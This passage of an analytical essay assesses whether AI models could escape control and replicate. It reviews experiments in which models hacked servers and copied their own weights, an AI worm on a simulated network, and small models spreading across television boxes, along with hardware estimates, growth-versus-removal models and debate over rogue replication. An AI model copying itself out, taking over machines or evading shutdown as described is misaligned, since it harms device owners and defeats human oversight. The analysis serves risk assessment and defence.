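The researchers restarted each step from a successful copy, so these figures do not show how often a whole chain would have worked. Multiplying them implies that about one attempt in 900 would get through all three servers if every copy had only one try. A refusal also breaks the chain, and Qwen refused in 327 of 421 runs on the third server. Counting refusals as failures lowers the estimate to about one attempt in 11,000.

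A separate experiment ran without interruption. The researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first. It broke into the second machine, installed its weights and harness there, passed on the prompt and started the new copy, which did the same to the next machine. The chain reached the fourth machine after 2 hours 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it there. They had again supplied suitable chips and weak targets, and had arranged for every copy to find its next target under the same name. A success rate can't be estimated from one completed chain. If the model's success rate of one in three held at each step, about one attempt in 27 would reach the fourth machine.

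Those calculations assume a single line of copies with one try each. A real outbreak could branch, and its copies could keep trying. A University of Toronto experiment from June 2026 comes closer to this. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026) built a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, around an open-weight model that runs on a single chip. They released it 15 times, for a week each time, on a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines.

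On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 of the 33 machines (70%) and installed itself on 20.4 (62%). The paper gives the first percentage as 73.8%, which matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 weaknesses instead of the 33 machines. The longest chains ran to seven generations of copies. Only 44% of individual attempts to take control succeeded, but many copies worked at the same time, and where one had failed, another tried again. The researchers also added three machines with weaknesses that had become public only after the model's training data ended. When given published information about these weaknesses, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts. Because the worm could rewrite its own code, the researchers checked the machines directly instead of relying only on its logs.

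The worm mostly spread its harness in these runs, rather than the model. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a chip that could run the model, and even those did not run it in the main experiment. The researchers had 30 chips for all the simulated networks, so every copy sent its requests to a shared pool. In a separate test, the worm also installed the model in 22 of 32 attempts. In a real outbreak of this kind, most copies would depend on a few infected machines with chips. If defenders found and disconnected those machines, the other copies would have no model unless they could reach one elsewhere.

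The Toronto team also gave its agent more help than Palisade had. The harness included guidance on attacking machines. The model kept making errors when it tried to install itself, so the researchers packaged the main steps into ready-made tools. With those tools, it installed a copy on 88% of the machines it controlled. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had antivirus or monitoring software. The network was also not divided into separate zones, and Guan and colleagues say that even basic divisions would have limited the spread substantially.

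Other choices the researchers made held the worm back. They gave it no means of hiding and used a small model some way behind the best ones. The worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Conventional worms spread much faster but stop working once people repair the flaws they exploit, whereas this one could look for other flaws.

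### How outside experts reacted

Experts outside the two teams mostly accepted the results but disagreed about how alarming they were. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, described Palisade's agent as "a worm with a planner attached". He thought the new part was how quickly success rates had risen. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said the agents had carried out fairly standard intrusion steps. He considered criminals with AI agents a more realistic near-term worry than a model roaming the internet by itself, and ranked self-replication below ordinary threats such as ransomware.

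Watkins also objected that models are too big to spread like computer worms, because moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would attract attention. He thought that replication by a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos was not currently feasible, given the resources it would need. The objection is good for the largest models but weaker for Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one chip and copied itself across three continents in an afternoon, though nobody was monitoring those networks for large transfers.

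David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was familiar with the worm study but not directly involved in it, was more worried. In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, he called the study a "wake-up call" and urged security experts to develop countermeasures as soon as possible. He also said that defenders can use the same technology to find and repair weaknesses. Nobody was doing this in the Toronto network, so the experiment cannot show whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

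### From these tests to an escape by a frontier model

None of these experiments had a frontier model copy its own weights. A Claude model trying to leave Anthropic would first have to obtain its weights, which the company protects. The closest evidence is from RepliBench, in which the models of early 2025 struggled to get past realistic defences around a set of weights. Models have become much more capable since then, but the public results do not show how much this ability has improved.

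The copy would also be harder to host. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter is more than eight times the size of the file that Opus 4.6 moved, and it needs about thirteen 80-gigabyte chips instead of two. A frontier model that had its weights and suitable hardware could probably install itself, because the work is much the same as installing Qwen, although spreading a model over more chips adds complications. Inferring that the model could obtain the weights and hardware is a much bigger step.

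The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 makes that step somewhat smaller, because OpenAI's models broke into a real company's systems. According to OpenAI, the models also compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure. A model trying to obtain its own weights would have to start with its developer's systems. Frontier models have broken into real systems and, on separate occasions, installed a model on a new machine. There is no public case of a model doing both, which would mean facing all the obstacles in a single attempt.

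There is still less evidence that a frontier model would try to replicate itself without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given a staged opportunity, the model tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. So a model can be inclined to do this, but here the researchers had deliberately given it a reason.

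The tests require much less extrapolation for open-weight models, because their weights are public and, in Palisade's experiments, they copied themselves to machines they had broken into. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that in a later Anthropic study, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests that left out some security steps. These models would still need a supply of real machines that are poorly defended and able to run them. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of the servers on the internet have suitable chips, though the number is growing and capable models are getting smaller.

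## Which machines could run an escaped model

An escaped model needs chips, which it could buy, rent or take over without permission. The total it could get in these ways, its reachable compute, is far less than all the computing power that exists, because most AI chips belong to companies that would eventually notice unauthorized use. Buying and renting take money and often require an identity check, and every model AISI tested in 2025 failed such checks.

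Figures in H100-equivalents usually compare chips by arithmetic speed, which is a poor guide to how well they run a finished model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 index that also compares hardware by its memory and by the links between chips. Memory comes first, because a machine that cannot hold the weights cannot run the model by itself at any useful speed. The table keeps back a fifth of each machine's memory as working space:

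| Machine | Memory | Largest model at one byte per parameter | Largest model at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | about 510 billion parameters | about 1 trillion |
| Well-equipped home computer | 128 GB | about 100 billion | about 200 billion |
| Gaming computer with one top graphics card | 32 GB | about 26 billion | about 51 billion |
| Cheap television box | 4 GB | about 3 billion | about 6 billion |

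### Data-centre servers

Only servers with several accelerators (chips built for AI work) can run the largest models at full speed. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and the total has grown since. A small number of cloud companies and AI developers own most of these chips. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release in 2023.

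Despite that spending, Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The shortage probably makes these chips harder for an escaped model to use. It raises rents, and a server already busy with paying customers slows down when someone else starts using it, which gives its owner a reason to investigate.

Renting chips is cheap for a company but harder to afford for a system with no income. The seven H100s needed to hold a trillion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter would cost about $184,000 a year, assuming a price of $3 an hour per chip. If those chips ran many copies at once, the cost per copy would be much lower.

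GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, shows what this hardware can run without anybody stealing weights. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* describes its licence as permissive. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model within weeks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The assessment found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its computer security abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

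Opus 4.6 was the most successful model in Air and colleagues' experiments. Similar scores in security tests don't guarantee the same result in those experiments, but they suggest that anyone could download a model with roughly the same skill about four months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3.

GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token, but all of them have to be in memory. The first model in the series, GLM-5, has 744 billion parameters. If GLM-5.2 is about the same size, its weights fill 744 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, or 372 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte. Holding the weights takes at least ten H100s, or five if they are compressed, and long texts need additional memory. The model is fast on such hardware. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on the model's release, gives its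 speed as 103 tokens a second, about ten times human reading speed.

People can run GLM-5.2 at home, but slowly. In a forum thread titled *GLM-5.2*, users discuss a workstation that keeps most of the model's weights in ordinary memory and leaves its graphics cards partly idle. One user estimates that it could theoretically produce 6 tokens a second, or about 500,000 a day. The estimate is anonymous, but it has the right order of magnitude for a machine that must read many gigabytes from slow memory for every token.

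### Workstations and gaming computers

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory and cost under $2,500 when Epoch AI studied what such cards could run. Some home computers offer more memory by sharing one pool between the processor and the graphics chip. *The Hardware Stood Still*, a newsletter article about running AI at home, predicts that the practical limit for one such machine will stay at 128 gigabytes until at least the end of 2026. It also describes enthusiasts linking several machines to run larger models.

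How fast a gaming card can run a model depends mainly on how quickly it can read the model's weights. An RTX 5090 reads about 1,800 gigabytes a second. A 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights for each token fills 16 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, so the card could generate at most about 110 tokens a second for a single user. If it reached only 30% of its nominal memory speed, as the data-centre hardware in Epoch AI's measurements did, it would generate about 34 tokens a second, which is still several times faster than a person reads.

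Good counts of these machines are hard to find. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, but most have too little memory for a 30-billion-parameter model. As a rough guess, the number that could hold one is probably in the millions. Households, small companies and universities own them, so no single company could switch them all off. But each owner has a fair chance of noticing an intruder, because a card working at full power is hot and loud and has little capacity left for games.

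### How models get smaller

Four developments let a machine run a better model than it could before, and they differ in how much they would help a model that has already escaped.

Storing each of a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory they need to a quarter, but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. This requires no new training run, so it could in principle work on a stolen or escaped frontier model.

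Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, which is called sparse activation. This reduces the data a machine has to read and the arithmetic it has to do, but not the memory it needs. Google's Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters uses about 4 billion of them for each token. At half a byte per parameter, a machine has to store 13 gigabytes but reads only about 2 gigabytes per token. Slow machines are therefore more useful for running such models, provided they can store the whole file. The developer has to choose this design before training.

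Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to train a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 this way. In Epoch AI's data, the original Qwen model scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and the distilled model, which was the same size, scored 62%. A 14-billion-parameter version scored 48%. But distillation requires a training run, and the new model may lack many of the larger one's abilities.

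Developers have also improved small models with better data and training methods. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper from the research organisation RAND, measured the combined effect using more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard. Puri averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, then examined how large a model had to be to reach a given average. The size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year, and the pattern was similar at higher scores. The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52%, so the trend is better evidence about modest abilities than about the most advanced ones.

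The paper then estimated what criminals could do with models below 30 billion parameters. Puri broke down past disinformation, fraud and voice-cloning campaigns into the text, images and audio they required, and measured the computing power needed to generate each piece. Ten V100s, data-centre chips from 2017, had more computing power than the upper estimate for any of the campaigns, and would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

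Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models of this size are good enough for disinformation campaigns, and that developers may have tuned some models to the tests. These campaigns also consist largely of short, separate outputs, whereas an agent that copies itself must complete a long series of steps, and one mistake can ruin the attempt. A machine that can run a good enough model for disinformation may therefore be unable to run one good enough for replication.

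Storing an escaped frontier model's weights with fewer bits would help it fit on smaller machines straight away. Distillation and better training would not, because they produce different models. They still matter because people keep releasing those models, and the model that spreads could be a small open one.

### The lag between the frontier and consumer machines

Epoch AI made the most recent measurement of how far models that run on consumer hardware trail the best models, using data up to August 2025. It found that one top gaming card could run models matching the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from July 2025 scored 53 on a combined index of model ability, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024. Even this short lag left a large gap in ability, since xAI's Grok 4, also released in July 2025, scored 68.

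Open-weight models of any size trail the leading models by less than those that run on gaming cards, but most need a server at the top of the range. Epoch AI put their average lag since January 2026 at four months, and reported in its June newsletter that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. These newer figures don't update the estimate for gaming cards, because a better open model may also be larger.

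If the lag of 6 to 12 months still holds, a gaming computer in December 2026 can run a model about as good as the leading models of December 2025 to June 2026, a period that includes the release of Opus 4.6. Epoch AI warns that the lag may be somewhat longer in practical use, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests. Its comparison also uses mostly question-and-answer tests, which demand less persistence than setting up software on an unfamiliar machine.

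In Palisade's replication experiments in May 2026, Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on a gaming card when compressed, succeeded more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a leading commercial model from six months earlier, but far less often than Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough and favors Qwen, which had a much smaller file to copy, but it suggests that the lag in replication is closer to months than to years.

### Cheap home devices

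Television boxes, routers and other internet-connected household devices are the least powerful machines in the table and the easiest to reach in large numbers. Their manufacturers often stop providing security updates, and few owners check what the devices are doing. Criminals already control millions of them in botnets, networks of infected devices.

The sizes of these botnets give a lower limit on how many such devices an intruder could reach. The Kimwolf botnet had more than 2 million devices at its peak, mostly off-brand television boxes and cheap routers, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). Another botnet, XCPE, which Google and its partners took down in November, had more than 1.3 million television boxes, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). Experts involved in the takedown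 expected it to cut the botnet's operators off from over 10 million other infected devices.

Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) explains that the manufacturer of the XCPE boxes deliberately built a backdoor into them and ran the botnet for profit. It sold access to criminals. The difference between renting computing power and taking it over can therefore be small, because a buyer would be paying to use machines without their owners' consent.

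A single device of this kind can run only a very small model. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) tried Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters on a 4-gigabyte home computer. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, the model was a 768-megabyte file and wrote about 13 tokens a second, a little faster than a person reads. The 4-billion-parameter version would have needed about 3.6 gigabytes, but the computer had only 3 free, so the table's figures for a television box are optimistic.

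Saxton's model passed six of eight simple checks. It was allowed to control three household devices and had to refuse requests to control others. When asked to switch on a garage light that was not on the list, it issued the command. The test was small, with six prompts on one evening, but a model that loses track of a three-item list would fail early in an attempt to replicate. To support replication, a cheap device therefore needs either a much better small model or help from other devices.

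### Anthropic's study

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman concluded from several separate experiments that small models might be months away from replicating on devices such as smart ovens and television boxes (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*).

In one experiment, researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each, with 4 gigabytes of memory per box. They ran the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model across all of them, since it was too large for any single box. The model generated 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a page of about 700 tokens takes half an hour, and if the model first reasons for 10,000 tokens, the answer starts to appear after seven hours. The experiment shows that such devices can run the model, but not that a model could install itself on them, because people had set it up.

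Another experiment tested whether a small model, with 9 billion parameters, could get another model running on nine types of unfamiliar machine. It succeeded on eight. 华尔街见闻 reports that the small model was Qwen3.5-9B, the model it installed was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the machines ranged from a small development board to a computer with a high-end gaming card. Conventional malware would have needed instructions for each type of machine in advance. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did not help, apparently because the small model failed to identify what to ask when it got stuck.

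The researchers also tested the whole process in an isolated network of eight emulated Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Here too, it installed Llama 3.1, because GLM-5.2 is around a hundred times too large for a 4-gigabyte device. The trials show that a model at GLM-5.2's level can carry out the spread, though the model it installed was far weaker than itself.

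Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026. A small model that copies its own weights from device to device might follow soon after.

Epoch AI's figures give a similar date. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. A lag of 6 to 12 months would put a model of that level on a gaming card between June and December 2026. Both forecasts may be too early, because they extend past improvement in general ability, and small models may be slower to catch up at completing long tasks, which is the weakness Zhou and Freeman observed. A gaming card also has eight times the memory of a television box, so a model that fits on the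 card would still have to run across many boxes.

The study has substantial caveats. The researchers removed some security steps from the trials. Saxton notes that they describe the results as an upper bound and say, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They also expect any such system to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days. Five trials on eight similar devices cannot show how often the process would work across thousands of different ones.

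### What two million television boxes could do

By the study's calculation, a botnet as large as Kimwolf, with two million devices, could form about 133,000 groups of 15, each running one copy of the 26-billion-parameter model. Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reports that their total output would be 80,000 tokens a second, equivalent to about 40 H100s.

The figure of 80,000 tokens a second does not follow from the other numbers. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second each, 133,000 groups would generate about 52,000 tokens a second. To reach 80,000, each group would have to generate 0.6 tokens a second, about one and a half times the measured speed. The comparison with 40 H100s implies that one H100 generates 2,000 tokens a second, so 52,000 would match the output of 26 H100s.

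Even 26 H100s may be too high an estimate. With 4 billion active parameters, the model needs about 8 billion operations per token, so 52,000 tokens a second require roughly 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second, less than half the peak speed of one H100. At the 5 to 20% of peak that Epoch AI assumed for work dominated by inference, two to eight H100s could do the same work if they served many users at once. The botnet is therefore equivalent to between 2 and 40 H100s, depending on how efficiently an H100 is assumed to run the model.

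All these figures assume that the intruder controls every device and that every group works as well as the researchers' boxes, which sat on the same local network. Boxes in different homes have slower links, and their owners unplug them. Better devices or a more efficient small model would raise the total, but it would still be tiny compared with the capacity of the world's data centres unless it rose a great deal. Forty H100s would fit in five servers, and are fewer than one in 300,000 of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026.

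These boxes make sense only for someone who doesn't pay for them. Two million boxes at $55 each would cost $110 million, while 40 H100s at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $1.2 million.

The botnet would produce its 52,000 tokens a second by running 133,000 copies of the model, each generating less than half a token a second. The same total output would support about 1,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. Many slow copies are suited to work that splits into small independent pieces, such as writing fraudulent messages. They are much less suitable for a long programming task, in which each step has to wait for the one before.

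### Hard to switch off is different from large

Anthropic's warning is mainly about control. Zhou and Freeman say that such a replicator would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that the company recommends making devices harder to infect but also preparing for "a world where [replicators] are here to stay". Both recommendations make sense even if the whole network of infected devices has less computing power than a few servers.

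Computing power is harder to switch off when the machines have many owners, when those owners wouldn't notice an intruder, and when the machines don't depend on a central service. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators has one owner, who can cut the power. The XCPE botnet had over a million unwitting hosts, but it depended on its operator's domains and servers, so Google could cut off the operator without visiting the hosts' homes. A botnet in which each group of devices carried its own model would not depend on an operator in this way.

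The machines' computing power limits what the copies can do. A few thousand tokens a second may be enough for a system to keep itself running, harass people or commit fraud. Doing research with thousands of fast copies takes far more, and training a large model also takes fast links between chips, which household devices lack. Describing a botnet as equal to a certain number of H100s can therefore mislead, because that many real H100s in one building could do some jobs that the botnet could not.

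Gaming computers could matter more than television boxes, but their importance is harder to estimate. An RTX 5090 reads its memory at a little over half the speed of an H100. By that measure, 1,000 of them would be worth roughly 500 H100s for running models that fit on one card, more than ten times the highest estimate for the 2-million-device botnet. Each computer would also run a 30-billion-parameter model at a useful speed on its own. But gaming computers are much scarcer than cheap devices, and the public experiments do not show how many an intruder could take over or how long their owners would take to notice.

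An escaped system could also survive on scattered devices and rent servers for harder work when it had money. Closing its rental accounts would then reduce its abilities without removing it. The system would need a model small enough to run on the scattered devices. A frontier model with a trillion parameters fills 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, so one copy would need the memory of more than 150 television boxes. For now, a model of that size would need data-centre servers or a few unusually well-equipped workstations.

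## Whether escaped copies could spread and survive

A single escaped copy is easily lost. Its server rental may run out, the machine's owner may reinstall the software, or the program may crash with nobody there to restart it. A population of copies can outlast such losses, but only if new copies appear faster than old ones disappear. A September 2025 paper cited by Live Science similarly argues that the ability to copy itself does not make an agent dangerous, and that persistence, autonomy and access to networks matter far more.

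### Growth and removal

Suppose each copy makes b new copies a day on average, and a fraction r of all copies disappears each day, mostly because defenders remove them. A population of N copies then changes by (b − r) × N a day. It grows exponentially if b is larger than r, and shrinks if r is larger.

Anthropic's researchers expect a replicator on household devices to double its numbers over days, so five days is a reasonable doubling time to try. With no removal, doubling in five days requires each copy to make about 0.139 new copies a day (b = ln 2 ÷ 5). Growth therefore stops once defenders remove about 14% of the copies a day. At that rate a copy lasts about a week on average and makes one new copy in that time.

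The table starts with 100 copies and applies different rates of removal:

| Copies removed per day | Change in the population | Copies after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | doubles every 5 days | about 410,000 |
| 5% | doubles every 8 days | about 20,000 |
| 10% | doubles every 18 days | about 1,000 |
| 14% | almost constant | about 90 |
| 20% | halves every 11 days | 2 or 3 |

Removing copies too slowly to stop their growth still greatly reduces their number. Removing 10% a day leaves about 1,000 copies after two months instead of 410,000. Delay also matters because growth compounds. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were active for nearly ten weeks before OpenAI began to stop them, and in that time a population that doubled every five days would grow about 12,000-fold.

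The number of copies can't grow exponentially forever, because they run out of machines. A simple model of infectious disease accounts for this by multiplying b by the share of reachable machines that are still free. The population then levels off when copies occupy a share 1 − r/b of the reachable machines. If defenders removed 10% of the copies a day, copies would end up on about 28% of those machines, and at 7% a day, on about half. In this model, a copy can retake a cleaned machine the next day. Repairing the weakness that let a copy in does more than deleting the copy, because it also removes the machine from those that copies can reach.

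Eradication is slow even when defenders are winning. At 20% a day, 100,000 copies would take about six months to fall to one, and if nobody checked the machine it was on, the growth could start again.

### METR's threat model

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by METR in November 2024, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes examine whether anything would reliably stop a population of rogue AI copies from becoming large. The scenario begins with a capable model whose weights its developer no longer controls, because the developer released them, somebody stole them or the model copied them to other machines. Copies of the model then have to earn money, use it to get chips and avoid being shut down.

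METR estimated that agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for one common kind of email fraud. Buying chips is harder for agents that have no legal identity, but METR did not expect basic identity checks to stop them. It also noted that anyone can buy gaming cards in a shop, and estimated that these cards made up roughly a tenth of the computing power then available for inference. To avoid shutdown, the agents could spread across many small groups of chips. After consulting specialists, METR concluded that competent agents could probably keep most of these groups hidden.

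METR found no decisive barrier to escaped copies growing into a population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. Its staff disagreed about how far weak agents would get, particularly whether they would grow past the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 GPUs.

That is less than a thousandth of the world's stock of AI chips, but it is a lot for a criminal enterprise. At $3 an hour per chip, rent would be about $263 million a year, so the agents would need roughly the income in METR's fraud estimate just to pay it. With those chips, they could run 9,000 to 15,000 copies of the hypothetical trillion-parameter model on very long texts, or several hundred thousand on short ones.

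Finding no decisive barrier does not mean the growth will happen, because the agents have to succeed at every step, and a moderate obstacle at each one could make the whole sequence unlikely. METR gave the threat lower priority than others, but its late-2025 assessment of an OpenAI model still treated rogue replication as one of two main precursors to an AI takeover, alongside AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold.

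In that assessment, METR thought it very unlikely that agents developed over the following six months could replicate in this way if progress stayed on trend. It reasoned that agents would need to be far more reliable to do so while police and fraud investigators were looking for them. Earlier agents had solved hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. The six months ended in the spring of 2026. In its Frontier Risk Report, published that May, METR was more worried about agents starting small rogue deployments inside AI companies, but it also found that agents were poor at staying hidden, which they would need to do well in METR's 2024 scenario.

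*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, is a bolder forecast. Its first wave of rogue agents begins in mid-2026, after the release of a capable open-weight model, and the population reaches about 100,000 by November 2026 and a million by the following April. Seven in ten agents in the first wave exist to earn money, many for the people who launched them. The Hugging Face incident, by comparison, involved about 1,200 agents, all of which OpenAI had started itself. Growth in the scenario slows quickly, and between November and April the population doubles only every 45 days. If the agents could double every five days when left alone, defenders would need to add less than two percentage points to their daily removal rate to stop the growth.

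### The debate over a point of no return

Earlier in 2024, researchers had argued about whether replication deserved this much attention. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2024), then at a French AI safety centre, called it a neglected threat and a probable point of no return. He considered an open or leaked model that could pay for its own survival and adapt to avoid detection. He argued that by the time anyone noticed the danger, people all over the world would have the weights. Restarting every server at every cloud provider would not be enough, because somebody could launch the model again, or a copy could lie dormant on a home computer.

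The rest of the argument is that escaped copies would evolve. Those that evade removal leave more copies, so the population should become better at surviving and more inclined to protect itself, whatever its original goals were. Segerie expected such agents to end up competing with people for energy and space. He gave a 60% probability that fully adaptive replication would set off an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control. But he thought society could probably stop early agents that adapt badly if they became disruptive enough, and he did not expect the first capable agents to kill anybody.

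Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that he did not find the threat very compelling. He argued that escaped agents would operate at the fringes of society and spend much of their effort evading the people trying to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading companies improved their models, with far less computing power. If they became rich enough to buy a lot of it, they would attract police attention. Ngo accepted that a superintelligent system could overcome these obstacles. For models of roughly human ability, he was more worried about the millions of copies that companies would be running deliberately, some of them doing sensitive work such as AI research.

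He also thought that people had misunderstood the purpose of the replication tests. Researchers had introduced them mainly as a benchmark that is easy to measure and roughly tracks other dangers. Ngo argued later in the discussion that replication is a low bar, because most people could do the tasks needed to buy computing power, while a direct threat would require hacking at an expert or superhuman level. Another participant agreed that replication alone was not very frightening, but pointed out that a low bar helps rule out danger, because a model that cannot keep itself running outside a company is unlikely to be a direct danger there.

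Part of Ngo's case has weakened since, because escaped agents do not have to do their own research to improve if developers keep publishing better models for them to download. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best models by about four months, so agents that switched to each new release could stay about that far behind, if they could get the hardware to run it. Defenders could still use the better models.

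Segerie's evolutionary argument also requires copies to differ in ways they can pass on, and exact copies of a weights file are identical. The copies might still inherit different instructions or harnesses, or some might change their weights with a small training run. An agent with a fixed model could therefore evolve to some extent, but probably not into something much more intelligent. Ngo considered the argument from natural selection fairly weak, though he did not give his reasons in that reply.

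This exchange mixed the question of whether people could remove every copy with the question of whether surviving copies would be very dangerous. One participant claimed only that rogue agents of about human ability might be hard to shut down completely, comparing them to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which have often survived determined efforts to eliminate them. The participant did not expect the agents to get even 5% of the world's AI chips. A reader of Segerie's post thought widespread replication could wreck the internet, with banks failing and almost every connected device suspect. The reader thought this could happen without an overall loss of control as long as robots were rare. Both positions are compatible with most of what Ngo wrote.

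In experiments in 2026, open-weight models copied themselves between poorly defended machines, so the ability to replicate is closer than it was when Segerie wrote. His point of no return depends on whether agents can support themselves for months while people try to remove them, which no public experiment has tested.

### Paying the rent

A population of copies that rents its machines can grow only as fast as its earnings allow. Segerie used the example of a chip that costs $1 an hour, or $24 a day. A copy that earned exactly $24 a day could keep itself running, but could not replace any copy that defenders removed. For the population to double every five days, with a week's rent paid in advance for each new copy, every copy would have to earn about $47 a day, nearly twice its rent.

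Competition may keep earnings below that level. Another commenter on Segerie's post predicted that companies would be the first to run agents that rent more servers and start more copies of themselves, with a human owner collecting the profit. These companies would bid down the price of AI work, or bid up the price of chips, until the two were about equal, leaving an escaped agent no profit to survive on. The commenter still worried that such businesses could drift out of their owners' control without crossing any obvious line.

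*The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a 2026 essay, reaches the same conclusion about a lone rogue copy, because any firm could start a new AI worker for less than it costs to keep the rogue running. Crime would not help the rogue either, because cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would run their own agents more cheaply.

This economic argument is a good one against a rogue population that pays for its computing power, and it is stronger during today's chip shortage because high rents are harder to cover. It does not apply to copies on machines they have taken over, which can survive without earning anything because somebody else pays for the hardware and electricity. Those copies are limited by how many suitable machines they can reach and how soon the owners notice. The argument is therefore a better reason to expect escaped copies to steal computing power than to expect them not to survive.

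### What raises and lowers the rate of removal

Removal should be fastest on rented servers, because a cloud provider can close an account without having to find a machine in somebody's house. Once the provider has identified one account run by a copy, it can search for similar accounts and close them together. A population that doubles every five days can survive losing 5% of its copies a day, but it might not survive losing nearly all of them in one afternoon. Copies that share a provider, a payment method or a pattern of behavior are at risk of being removed together.

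Copies running on hijacked machines have to be detected before anyone can remove them. Network monitoring helps because weights are large files, and a copy that depends on a model elsewhere has to keep contacting it. The Belfer Center's *Zero Botnets* proposes more observatories that watch internet traffic for infected machines and more support for the international groups that take botnets down, an approach it found technically feasible. It is harder to decide who has the authority to inspect the traffic or to act on someone else's machine.

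Patching blocks new copies and shrinks the pool of available machines, but attackers exploit new flaws quickly. Trend Micro's *The Industrialization of Botnets*, which draws on data from 2025, found that criminals took 72 hours on average to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack. A company that patches once a month would be exposed for most of that month. Existing botnets already concentrate where patching is worst, with internet-connected devices such as cameras and routers making up about 80% of the targets in the data. Another 15% were business systems and 5% were in the cloud.

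Copies can survive on neglected devices even when the average removal rate looks high enough to eliminate them. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 copies are on well-run machines, where defenders remove 30% a day, and the other 100 are on neglected devices, where they remove 2%. The average is about 27% a day, almost twice what is needed to stop a population that would otherwise double every five days. But if copies spread only to machines like their own, the 900 shrink to about 7 in a month while the 100 grow to about 3,500. Defenders might think they had stopped the spread, because the total falls at first.

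Removing escaped copies is also slow where a provider ignores foreign requests or a government sees no reason to help. Strict rules on chips and cloud customers would help less if agents could move to places with laxer rules. But a large model cannot move to a country, or a kind of device, that lacks the chips to run it.

Copies that adapt are harder to remove because a single repair no longer stops all of them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the Toronto worm team's conclusion that "no single point of control can be taken offline" to stop the spread. However, all copies of the worm they ran depended on a shared pool of chips, which could be taken offline. A worm whose copies each carried their own model would not have this weakness, but it could spread only to machines able to run the model.

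Nobody was defending the machines or cleaning them up while the agents spread, so none of the experiments measured removal. They provide some evidence about the rate at which copies spread (b) and almost none about the rate at which they are removed (r). Growth depends on the difference between the two, so these experiments aren't enough to estimate whether a population of copies would grow on the real internet.

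### Shutting down a widespread system

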